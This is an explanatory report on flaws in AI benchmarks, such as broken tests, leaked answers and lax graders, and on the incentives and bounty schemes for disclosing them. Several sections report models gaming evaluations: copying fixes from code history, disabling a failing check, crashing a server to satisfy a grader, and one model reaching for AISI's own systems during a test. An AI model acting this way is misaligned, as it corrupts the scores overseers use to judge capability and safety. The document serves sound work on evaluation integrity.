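# Incentives for finding and disclosing flaws in AI evaluations

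## What a flaw in an AI evaluation is and how one comes to light

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. Labs, the companies that develop AI models, publish evaluation scores with most new models. Companies cite these scores in press releases, and investors use them to justify valuations (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). Labs also use them when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed, shared tests on which anyone can compare the scores of different systems.

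An evaluation flaw is a defect in a test's tasks, answers, grading or set-up that makes a score misstate what the test's builders wanted to measure. Prominent tests have such flaws too. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, were broken. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro to other labs only that February, to replace an older benchmark it had given up on for similar reasons.

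### The parts of an evaluation

Many of the best-documented flaws come from the SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks. Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Each task gives the model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code from before a human programmer fixed the bug. The model has to change the code to fix the bug, and automated tests grade the change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. The model sees neither set and gets credit only if every test passes. Most of what follows concerns SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks from 2024. To produce it, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks. According to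 SWE-bench's own description, they checked that the problem descriptions were clear, the tests correct and the tasks solvable.

Nearly every automated evaluation has some version of these five parts: a task, a reference answer (here the human programmer's fix), a grader, a test environment and a reported score. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer passes. The test environment is the sealed-off computer on which the model works, with whatever files, tools and network access it has there.

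A task is flawed when its grading doesn't match its description. One SWE-bench Verified task comes from a code change that fixed three separate bugs. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives a smaller example from SWE-Bench Pro, where the instructions specified a single space and the hidden test required two.

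Reference answers are usually correct, but they or the test questions can reach a model before or during the test. This is called contamination. SWE-bench draws on public code, which labs also use as training data, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human fix for certain tasks, sometimes word for word.

Graders can be too strict or too lax. In one Verified task the human programmer happened to add a helper function with a particular name. The tests look for that name, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that calls the function anything else fails. Laxness is harder to see from the score alone. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), people who look after the software projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests, and they would have turned many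 of them away. (A reviewer can turn down working code over its style, so not every rejection is a grading error.)

The test environment may be broken, so that nobody could do the task, or it may contain the answer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the standards agency NIST, tested models on a set of hacking puzzles, but someone had left a solution in a configuration file that the models could open. CAISI later learned of this because the models had found the solution.

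Even when the tasks are sound, evaluators must decide what counts towards the score. METR (2026), a research group that tests frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is roughly the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR caught the model exploiting bugs in the tests, or using forbidden strategies, at a higher rate than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. R&D World reported that counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

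A test's narrowness does not count as a flaw here. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, observe that the benchmark consists mostly of simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. That limits what anyone should infer from a score, but the score could still accurately measure how well a model fixes simple bugs.

### False passes and false failures

An evaluation produces a false pass when it credits a system for a task the system did not do as intended, and a false failure when it rejects a correct answer or a valid solution. Even specialists mix the two up. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), whose auditing tool BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, write in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that incorrect solutions could pass. OpenAI had reported nearly the opposite, that the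 tests rejected correct solutions.

That audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark of 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362.

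The choice of tasks also shaped what the engineers could find. An audit that starts from failures will find false failures but miss tasks that every model passes for a bad reason. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro looked for both. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. Engineers judged 34.1% of the benchmark broken, while the figure was 27.4% in a parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final call. The two reviews differed most on lax tests, which were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review.

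A task can also have both an unfair test and a leaked answer. The tests for one Verified task require a parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for, so a model working only from the description should normally fail. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's later history. By OpenAI's count, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had thought almost impossible. Models that were exposed to the answers score higher on tasks like these than models that weren't, so the benchmark score increasingly reflects that exposure.

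The effect of an error depends on what a pass means. On an ordinary capability test, false passes make a model look better than it is, and false failures make it look worse. Either kind of error can affect some models more than others, so it can change their ranking as well as their scores. CAISI's *Background* notes that loopholes in effect penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely.

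Safety evaluations are less intuitive because some of them test for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer system, and a low score is the reassuring result. A false failure on such a test makes the model look safer than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 6,390 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did during a test, and AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists refusals and faults in the use of tools among the problems found. A model that refuses a hacking task, or whose tools break halfway through, can get the same zero as a model that lacks the skill. Someone who later gets round the refusal, or supplies working tools, may find that the model had the skill all along. A false pass makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which may delay a release needlessly but errs towards caution.

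Other safety evaluations test how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests. A pass on these is reassuring, so the main concern is a false pass. OpenAI says of its own process that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are a lab's arguments that a model is safe to deploy.

### What CAISI found by reading transcripts

False passes leave traces in transcripts, which show how the model got its answer, but there are too many transcripts for people to read them all. In late 2025 CAISI reviewed its old transcripts with a tool that uses language models to score each one against a list of known ways to cheat. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the tool. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task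 should measure and how someone implemented it. The term implies nothing about motive. They sort the cases into two categories.

Solution contamination occurs when a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. On Cybench, a benchmark built from past hacking competitions for humans, models found published solutions by searching the web. On SWE-bench Verified, they looked up newer versions of the software in which the bug was already fixed. CAISI distinguishes this from contamination in training, since it happens during the test and can affect a benchmark that is newer than the model.

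Grader gaming is when a model satisfies the scoring system without doing the task. One model was asked to fix the cause of a failing software check and switched the check off instead. In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the task is to attack a server through one specified weakness. Models instead overloaded the server until it stopped responding, and the grader checked only whether the server had gone down.

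| Benchmark | Category | Share of transcripts with a success due to cheating (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Except on CVE-Bench, these rates are too small to change anyone's view of a model. Attempts were much more common than successes. Every model on Cybench tried at least once to guess an answer outright, but none guessed correctly. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the problem lies in the tasks.

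These low rates can't be assumed to hold for current systems, because CAISI's transcripts came from models of 2025 and earlier. In 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, audited runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and reported that in 57% of them the model found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost verbatim. In another 9%, it found the fix in the code history supplied with the task. A leak that hardly mattered with one generation of models can evidently make a test unreliable for a later one, though the two sets of figures don't measure a trend because the conditions differed.

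### IQuest-Coder-V1: from a flaw to a corrected score

In January 2026, programmers on the discussion site Hacker News were discussing IQuest-Coder-V1, a new family of coding models from the developer IQuestLab. A fairly small model in the family, with 40 billion parameters, had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. One commenter asked how that could be, and another guessed that test data had got into the training set.

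The cause was simpler. Software projects keep a history of every change, and the model looked at this history during the test. IQuestLab's copies of the projects still included changes made after each bug report, including the human fix. Commenters credited participants in an X thread started by a user called xeophon with working this out, which was possible because IQuestLab had published the full transcripts of its test runs. Somebody also filed the problem as a public issue on the model's GitHub page.

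Members of the SWE-bench team had already explained in a Hacker News discussion that they had patched the flaw, and that it had gone unnoticed partly because only recent models seemed to exploit it. In January a member of the team repeated that the current version was safe and asked people to use it. IQuestLab had apparently run an old copy. According to aicybr's blog review *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developer then reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%. The developer's *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), released in March, gives the same score.

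Wang and colleagues write that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying from the history. Its score of 81.4% is 407 tasks out of 500, so losing a quarter of them, about 100 tasks, would have lowered the score to around 61%. The score fell by only 26 tasks. Either the model could solve most of the roughly 100 tasks without the history, or the "quarter" includes runs in which it looked at the history without needing to. Chance variation between runs may also account for some of the gap. The number of runs in which a model cheated is therefore a poor guide to how far the score is off, and the only way to find out is to fix the flaw and run the test again.

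Some evaluators closed this leak in their own setups. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the group deletes all code history later than the bug report and blocks network access. The same type of leak also turned up in SWE-Bench Pro. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped that benchmark from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from project histories. Switching to another test changed the order of the models in the ranking.

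### Flaws in tests and flaws in models

A flaw in an evaluation is different from a flaw in a model, such as a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The developer is responsible for fixing a jailbreak, which matters to people who use the model or could be harmed through it. A leaky benchmark is the responsibility of whoever publishes it, and it distorts the score of any model tested on it, including models that do not exist yet.

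A single incident can involve both a flaw in the test and a flaw in the model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, describes a hacking test that staff had accidentally misconfigured, making it unsolvable. The model kept trying, even running code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, and it set off a security alert. This behaviour was a flaw in the model that repairing the test would not have fixed. CAISI makes a similar distinction. It judges the validity of a measurement only by whether a solution went against the evaluator's intent, and it treats a model's willingness to break the spirit of its instructions as a separate problem.

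This distinction affects whether the person who finds a flaw gets paid. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws, and most bounties in AI cover only flaws in models and products. Someone who finds a way past a chatbot's safeguards may therefore be paid for it, but someone who finds that a famous benchmark leaks its answers can usually only post the finding on X.

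Five groups are involved when an evaluation has a flaw. Maintainers, such as the SWE-bench team, publish the evaluation and can correct it. Labs run their models on it and report the scores. Outside researchers, from university groups to anonymous people on social media, look for flaws but have no formal duty to. Government institutes such as CAISI and AISI run their own evaluations and advise others on how to run them. Users of scores, such as buyers, investors and ranking firms, base decisions on them but seldom see a transcript. Some organizations belong to more than one group. OpenAI, for example, helped create SWE-bench Verified, reported its own models' scores on it for well over a year, and then published an audit in which it declared the benchmark unfit.

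## Who gains from finding a flaw and who gains from silence

Accurate scores would help nearly everyone in these five groups, but that may not be reason enough for any of them to spend a week reading test code. Searching takes time and computing power, many searches find nothing, and people who do find a flaw may end up worse off for reporting it.

### A rule for searching and reporting

Anyone who might look for flaws faces two decisions: whether to search and, after finding something, whether to report it. Let p be the chance that a search finds a flaw, and c the cost of the search. Let b be the bounty (zero if nobody offers one), r the gain in reputation from reporting, and d the cost of reporting, which includes the hours spent arguing the case and any legal or professional risk. Finally, let h be the value of keeping the flaw to oneself. A person who has found a flaw reports it if

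b + r − d > h

and searches in the first place if

p × max(b + r − d, h) > c

where "max" means the larger of the two amounts, since the finder will take whichever option pays better.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a search costs $2,000 and has a one in five chance of finding a flaw (p = 0.2), so each flaw costs $10,000 to find on average. Reporting a flaw brings $3,000 worth of reputation and costs $1,000, so an outsider who has no use for the flaw (h = 0) nets $2,000 by reporting it. Without a bounty, the expected return from a search is 0.2 × $2,000 = $400, far less than the search costs. A search is worthwhile for the outsider only if the bounty exceeds $8,000, which raises the net reward for each flaw above the $10,000 average cost of finding it.

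A developer might value the flaw at $50,000, perhaps because it can tune its models to exploit it. A search is then worth 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000 to the developer, so it would search without any bounty. If it finds the flaw, it will stay silent unless the bounty exceeds $48,000. A bounty of $9,000 would therefore lead outsiders to search but would not change the developer's behaviour.

The bounty has to exceed max(c/p, h) − r + d, where c/p is the average cost of finding a flaw. Both thresholds come from this formula.

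People who come across a flaw by accident have no search cost. The outsider in the example would report such a flaw without being paid, because the $3,000 gain in reputation exceeds the $1,000 of trouble. Something similar happened with IQuest-Coder-V1, when curious programmers found a flaw while reading transcripts that the developer had already published. If AI tools brought the cost of a search below $400, the same outsider would search for flaws even without a bounty.

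The main proposals for getting more flaws reported each change a different part of the finder's incentives. Bounties increase the reward for reporting a flaw, legal protection reduces the risk of disclosing it, and auditing with AI reduces the effort needed to find it. Funding independent evaluators gives the search to people who have little reason to keep a flaw secret.

The rule leaves out some factors, such as the chance that somebody else might discover the flaw, which makes keeping it secret worth less. If the developer expects an even chance that a rival exposes the flaw before the developer can profit, h falls to $25,000 and the bounty needed falls to $23,000. Reputation is also very hard to put a dollar value on. The rule is therefore better for showing whether each party leans toward disclosure or silence than for setting the size of a bounty.

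### Labs and their own scores

For a lab, repairing a test may change its own score, and r should include that effect. Suppose the change is worth $20,000, another invented figure. If the flaw is a false failure that lowers the lab's score, reporting it is worth $3,000 + $20,000 − $1,000 = $22,000. A search is then worth $4,400, so the lab searches and reports without a bounty. If the flaw is a false pass that raises the score, reporting it costs the lab $18,000. The lab would need a bounty of more than $18,000 to report a false pass it already knew about, and more than $28,000 to search for one.

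Unlike the developer with the $50,000 secret, this lab benefits from the false pass whether or not it knows about the flaw. Its easiest course is never to look, so the flaw can survive without anyone concealing it.

Even honest reports can make a score less accurate if they all favour the same side. Suppose a model can do 70 of the 100 tasks in a test. The grader wrongly rejects five of its good answers and wrongly accepts five bad ones, so the score is still 70. If the lab reports only the five false failures and the maintainers fix them, the score rises to 75, which is five points too high even though every correction was valid.

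Labs clearly care about such differences. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. Meta also entered a specially tuned version of one Llama 4 model in LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), that version differed substantially from the one Meta released. Both episodes suggest that a lab may put in some effort and risk some damage to its reputation to get a better score, though neither involved a defect in a test.

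Anthropic reported a false failure in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which the model plays a customer service agent. In the airline section, Claude Opus 4.5 helped customers in ways the written policy technically allowed, but the grader expected it to refuse. Anthropic corrected this and other faults, sent the fixes to the benchmark's authors, and described them in the model's system card, the document of test results that accompanies a release. On the corrected version, the model's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 70% to 77.4%. Anthropic advised against using the original section to compare models, and it left the section out of its next flagship's results because the maintainers had not yet adopted the fixes.

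Fixing a flawed evaluation can also help a lab's rivals. Anthropic changed the grading instructions for BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, because the original instructions marked some correct answers wrong. When it regraded OpenAI's GPT-5 with the new instructions, the score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%, the same as Claude Opus 4.5's best result. A lab has less reason to fix an evaluation if it expects the fix to help its competitors equally.

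Labs do sometimes publicise flaws that flatter them. Anthropic found that rephrased questions and official solutions from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, had remained in its training data despite its efforts to remove them. It printed a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.5 works out one answer and then writes down a different, correct one, apparently from memory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 99.79% on the same test and warns that contamination may have inflated it. The admission may have done Anthropic little harm, though, since the score stayed in the document.

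### How safety tests change the calculation

A lab has the same incentives on tests of safe behaviour as on ordinary capability tests. Tests for dangerous capabilities reverse those incentives, because a low score is the reassuring result.

| Type of test | False pass | False failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary capability | Lab gains from silence | Lab gains from reporting |
| Dangerous capability | Lab gains from reporting | Lab gains from silence |
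| Safe behaviour | Lab gains from silence | Lab gains from reporting |

The table covers only the immediate effect on scores and releases. A lab also loses if it releases a model that turns out to be dangerous, and many of its staff would want to know beforehand. But that loss is uncertain and comes later, while a delayed release costs money immediately.

The same benchmark can be used to market a model and to assess its risks. Anthropic advertised its overall score on SWE-bench Verified and also used 45 of the harder tasks as a checkpoint for risks from autonomous AI. OpenAI tracked a similar capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A grader that rejects working code therefore makes a model look worse to customers and safer to those deciding whether to release it.

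Anthropic partly guards against false failures. When it assesses dangerous capabilities, it combines the highest scores that any version of the model achieved during training, and in most of its autonomy tests it reports the best of 30 trials. This protects against a tool that breaks occasionally, but not against a grader that always rejects correct work.

Outsiders are poorly placed to find flaws in labs' evaluations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared labs' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM and found that reporting practices varied considerably. Readers may need more detail on how hard a lab tried to get the best performance out of a model before they can judge whether the score reflects what the model can do. Labs may have good security reasons for withholding sample questions, but outsiders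 are then much less likely to find a flaw.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concedes that developers have reason to disclose selectively. It argues that selective disclosure becomes harder when a model's documentation has to agree with its usage policy and licence. This requirement might expose contradictory claims, but a failure that a private test recorded wrongly needn't contradict anything in those documents.

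### Competitors, maintainers and others

A lab gains by exposing a flaw that raises a rival's score more than its own. Labs whose models tend to do tasks as intended therefore have the most reason to complain about a loophole. A lab that can train its own model to exploit the loophole may do that instead of reporting it. Labs also examine tests that other people wrote, as the Chinese lab Z.ai did with the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench.

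Competitors can also have a product to promote. When Cursor showed how often models found published fixes during public coding tests, it explained why it prefers tests built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. Cursor's measurements may be sound, and it described the stricter set-up it used. But a company with its own benchmark gains from doubts about public ones, so readers have reason to ask which flaws it would be slow to publish.

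Maintainers have a reason to repair their benchmark because they want people to trust and use it, but repairs take work and break comparisons with earlier scores. A large enough correction can even end a benchmark's usefulness. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In December 2025 its maintainers wrote, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that Nicholas Carlini, who was not on their team, had told them about a better result and several grading errors. Running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had raised its score from 42% to 78%. The maintainers then accepted the model's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth that had become impossible, which raised the score to 95%.

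The benchmark's developers checked the report in three days and declared the benchmark solved. They could act quickly because they had a second set of papers in reserve for when scores passed 80%. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, names Carlini as the source of the new result, so the report brought some public credit. Anthropic also gained, since the grading errors had marked correct answers as wrong and lowered its model's score.

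Other people who report flaws get nothing back. One person audited all of SWE-Bench Pro and judged between 15% and 24% of the tasks unsolvable. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a comment in which this auditor describes raising the problem with the maintainers and getting no reply. This silence lowers r for the next person, who can't expect thanks or a fix.

Academics' careers depend on publications, so r is their most important term. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) observes that the field treats curating and documenting datasets as lower-status work than inventing new models. Checking 500 answer keys therefore does much less for a career than breaking several famous benchmarks at once, as the press coverage of the Berkeley team's work suggests. Academic incentives probably favour exposing spectacular false passes over small grading errors, even where the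 small errors distort more scores.

A lab's employees are often best placed to find flaws. They read transcripts as part of the job, so p is high and c is close to zero, but d can deter them from disclosing what they find. Suppose going public carries a 10% risk of losing a job worth $300,000, an expected cost of $30,000. If the reputational gain is worth $3,000, even an employee with no loyalty to the firm and no shares in it would need a bounty above $27,000 to gain from disclosing the flaw. Telling a manager is much less risky, but the lab may then fix its own copy of the test while other users continue with the broken one.

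Employees also face release deadlines. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate that same model. It warns that teams in this position may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Government institutes have no model to sell, so they gain little from an inflated score. CAISI even reported that cheating succeeded most often on its own version of CVE-Bench. But their access to models can be limited. According to Anthropic, CAISI had one week to test whether Claude Opus 4.6 could help with biological weapons, which limits what it could find. An institute that relies on labs' cooperation may also hesitate to embarrass them, although this is a guess from the incentives, without a documented case to support it.

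### OpenAI and SWE-bench Verified

Labs' publications can be used to test the claim that labs report only the flaws that hurt them. The best-known case is OpenAI's audit of 23 February 2026, after which the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same.

OpenAI had a lot to lose by disclosing the benchmark's flaws. It had helped create the benchmark in August 2024, when three experts independently reviewed every task, and it now had to announce that the reviews had missed many faults. It also disclosed that GPT-5.2 had apparently seen material from the test in training, which cast doubt on OpenAI's own past scores. And it gave up a measure it had used to track a risk.

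OpenAI also had something to gain from dropping SWE-bench Verified, because it was slightly behind. METR notes that Anthropic's models had led on the benchmark for most of its history. In the comparison that Anthropic published that month, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%, which put OpenAI behind by four or five tasks out of 500. This doesn't establish OpenAI's motive, and a gap that small gives a lab only a weak reason to abandon a test.

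OpenAI's choice of tasks fits the rule. It started from tasks that its own model o3 often failed, which is where false failures turn up. But OpenAI didn't use the findings to claim a higher score, and its evidence of contamination concerned false passes, including its own. OpenAI gathered that evidence by having GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns for each task. GPT-5 had the reference answer and varied its approach to see what the models would reveal, and another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. OpenAI published examples of contamination in all three models but didn't give a rate for each, so readers can't tell whose scores had benefited most or whether raising the subject hurt OpenAI relative to its rivals.

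OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. One day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from it. The most common fault was lenient tests that barely checked the feature a model was supposed to build. Unlike OpenAI's audit, the random sample included tasks that models pass. The analysis relied heavily on Claude, but OpenAI's engineers later reported lax tests too.

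OpenAI withdrew its recommendation only in the middle of the year. By then, The Decoder reports, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark. The second audit counts against a simple reading of the rule, because it covered lax tests that inflate scores and led OpenAI to retract advice it had given a few months earlier.

OpenAI published both audits when the best scores had reached about 80%. On Verified, the leading score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On Pro, OpenAI reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A benchmark with little room left for improvement is less useful for advertising, so a lab loses less by criticising it. CORE-Bench's maintainers favour another explanation, that flaws become visible only when models are good enough to run into them. When they built their test, the top score was around 20%, and hardly anyone could tell a grading error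 from an ordinary failure. Both explanations predict late disclosure, and there are too few cases here to tell them apart.

### Anthropic and BrowseComp

BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions that a model answers by searching the web. Anthropic's February 2026 system card gave Claude Opus 4.6 the best result to date. On 6 March the company lowered the model's scores after an improved detection system found answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. It recorded the change in the system card and published a separate blog post about it.

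Anthropic scored the newly found cases in two ways. When a single copy of the model worked alone, the system flagged three more answers. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. When several copies worked together, the system flagged 11. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model got eight of the 11 right, so that score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Rerunning the questions is arguably fairer, since it tests what the model can do unaided, but it also lowers the lab's score less.

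This disclosure went against Anthropic's interest in a higher score. The company told readers that its model had found answers improperly and lowered its own figures, and it could not be sure that competitors would search their transcripts as carefully. But it could expect some credit for candour, and the leaks made a rival's benchmark look worse.

The episode is a weak test of the rule because little was at stake. The correction affected three questions out of 1,266 and lowered Anthropic's score by a quarter of a percentage point. Even a lab that placed only a modest value on its reputation would accept that loss. A similar correction in February had lowered Anthropic's score on another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, from 53.1% to 53.0%. If a lab voluntarily gave up ten points and first place, that would be much stronger evidence that reputation can outweigh the benefit of silence.

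More basically, no disclosure can refute the rule, because nobody observes r directly and a large enough concern for reputation could explain any disclosure, however damaging to the lab. The record also leaves out flaws that labs found and kept quiet about, or never looked for. The published cases show that labs sometimes disclose a false pass in their own favour, but they can't show how often labs stay silent.

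### Why too few people pay for accurate tests

When a maintainer repairs a benchmark, everyone who relies on its scores benefits, including people who contributed nothing. Suppose a repair is worth $100,000 to all users together, and the outsider in the earlier example has a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw. A $2,000 search is then worth an expected $20,000 to users, so it is plainly worth doing. But the outsider would receive only $2,000 for finding a flaw, an expected return of $400, so the search doesn't happen.

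*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats this as a public good, something many people can use at once and whose producer can't easily charge them all. In its economic model, a benchmark score is the system's true quality plus a systematic bias plus random error divided by B, the benchmark's validity. A higher B makes the score track quality more precisely. The paper's list of the costs of validity includes expert question writers, audits for contamination and attempts to break the test, so it covers searching for flaws.

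Let V(B) be the value of validity to society. Society does best by investing in validity until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of value. A private producer receives only a share α of that value, between 0 and 1, so it compares its costs with αV(B) and invests less than the social optimum (Proposition 4).

The shortfall can be much larger than one would expect from α. Suppose the value of a benchmark grows with the square root of the money spent on it. A producer that captures a tenth of the value will spend a hundredth of the ideal amount.

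The proposition follows almost directly from the assumption that α is below 1, so what matters is how far below. Esposito and Zhang don't estimate this and list it as a question for future research. Two other features of their model fit evaluation flaws imperfectly. They put leaked answers in the bias term, but B divides only the random error, so greater validity doesn't reduce the bias in that equation. They also describe benchmarks as goods that one group can use without leaving less for the next. Their own account of contamination suggests otherwise, because each public use of a question makes its answer more likely to end up in training data. Neither point overturns Proposition 4, which requires only that a valid benchmark has value its producer can't capture.

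Proposition 5 considers how a firm can put effort into shifting a benchmark's weight towards tasks its systems do well. The return on that effort rises with the reward for each extra point of score and with how open the benchmark's designers are to pressure. If regulators or large buyers start to rely on a score, influencing the test becomes more profitable. Esposito and Zhang take influence to include choosing tasks and deciding when to retire unfavourable ones. Funding is another possible route, as when OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark.

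Selective reporting of flaws also fits this description. A lab that reports only the false failures that hurt it biases the test in its own favour, even though each report is true. The proposition leaves out that rivals have the opposite incentive. Higher stakes also make it more rewarding to expose a competitor's false passes, so if several labs audit the same test, some of the bias could cancel out. Flaws that raise every lab's score equally would remain, because no lab gains an advantage by reporting them.

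The paper's data come from micro1, a company that recruits professionals and supplies their labour for AI training and evaluation. Esposito and Zhang use its records on more than 1,000 workers to argue that people who can write hard test questions are scarce. Pay premiums for the most difficult quarter of tasks were about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter. Esposito and Zhang also recommend public funding for such experts and suggest that current rates may underpay them. A company that sells expert labour would benefit if governments took that advice, which is a reason to confirm the wage figures independently. Propositions 4 and 5 don't depend on those figures because they follow from the algebra alone.

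## The case for paying outsiders for each flaw

The outsider in the earlier example would not spend $2,000 on a search that was worth $20,000 to the benchmark's users. Supporters of bounties want to make such searches worthwhile for outsiders by paying for results. If a repair is worth $100,000 to users and a bounty of just over $8,000 is enough to start the search, any bounty between those figures leaves both sides better off. The buyer pays nothing for the four searches in five that fail. It also does not have to know in advance who is good at this work, which is useful because the people who find flaws range from professional researchers to strangers on X.

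Software companies have paid outsiders for reports of security flaws, or vulnerabilities, for years. Zrahia (2024), in *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs*, compares three ways governments could get more of them found and disclosed: building security testing into software development, buying up dangerous vulnerabilities, or promoting bounties. Zrahia rates bounties highest, partly because both companies and researchers can join easily, but concedes that the ratings are subjective. Nearly all the theory behind bounties concerns software security, and parts of it apply to benchmarks better than others.

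### What an unclaimed reward tells users

A bounty can also measure quality. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. To estimate this cost, a company offers a fixed reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one reported. Once the reports stop, the company can claim that breaking its product costs at least as much as the reward, since anyone who could do it for less would have collected the reward. Schechter's *How to Buy Better Testing Using Competition to Get the Most Security* (2002) likewise treats the market price of finding a defect as a measure of quality.

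A benchmark's maintainers could make the same kind of claim. If a $5,000 bounty goes unclaimed and reporting a flaw would also bring reputation worth a net $2,000, then by the earlier rule, finding a flaw must cost more than $7,000 on average for everyone who seriously considered looking. A buyer would learn more from that than from the maintainers' assurance that they had checked the answers.

It would not show that the benchmark is safe from everyone. Schechter gives the example of a thief, who won't spend $1,000 to steal $100. But a developer that values a flaw at $50,000 will spend $7,000 to find it.

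A reward can also go unclaimed because few capable people have heard of it, and any assurance that an unclaimed reward gives weakens over time. Ozment (2004) points out in *Bug Auctions* that companies often receive a burst of new bug reports after releasing a product, because customers use it in ways the testers never tried. New AI models similarly expose flaws in benchmarks, as they did with CORE-Bench. A bounty that went unclaimed when models were weaker is weak evidence that a test will hold up with stronger ones.

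Schechter suggests starting with a low reward and raising it over time, so that the company doesn't overpay for easy finds. Ozment analyses this as an auction in which many sellers compete for one buyer. The reward rises until somebody reports a flaw and then drops back to its starting level. Suppose it rises by $10 a day, and a tester who already has a flaw is deciding whether to wait. If q is the daily chance that someone else reports the flaw first, and R is the current reward, waiting another day pays as long as

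q × R < (1 − q) × $10

If there is a 2% chance each day that someone else will report the flaw first, the tester should wait until the reward reaches $490. If the chance is 5%, the tester should report at $190. Competition saves the buyer money, but the tester may still withhold the flaw for weeks. For a benchmark that labs cite in every product launch, a fixed reward is probably worth the extra cost.

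Some of Ozment's other suggestions suit benchmarks better. The buyer can start with a high reward, because testers have to learn how a product works before they can find flaws. It can credit finders publicly. It can also have a trusted third party hold the prize money and judge the reports, so that the buyer can't avoid paying by calling a serious flaw trivial or claiming it already knew about it.

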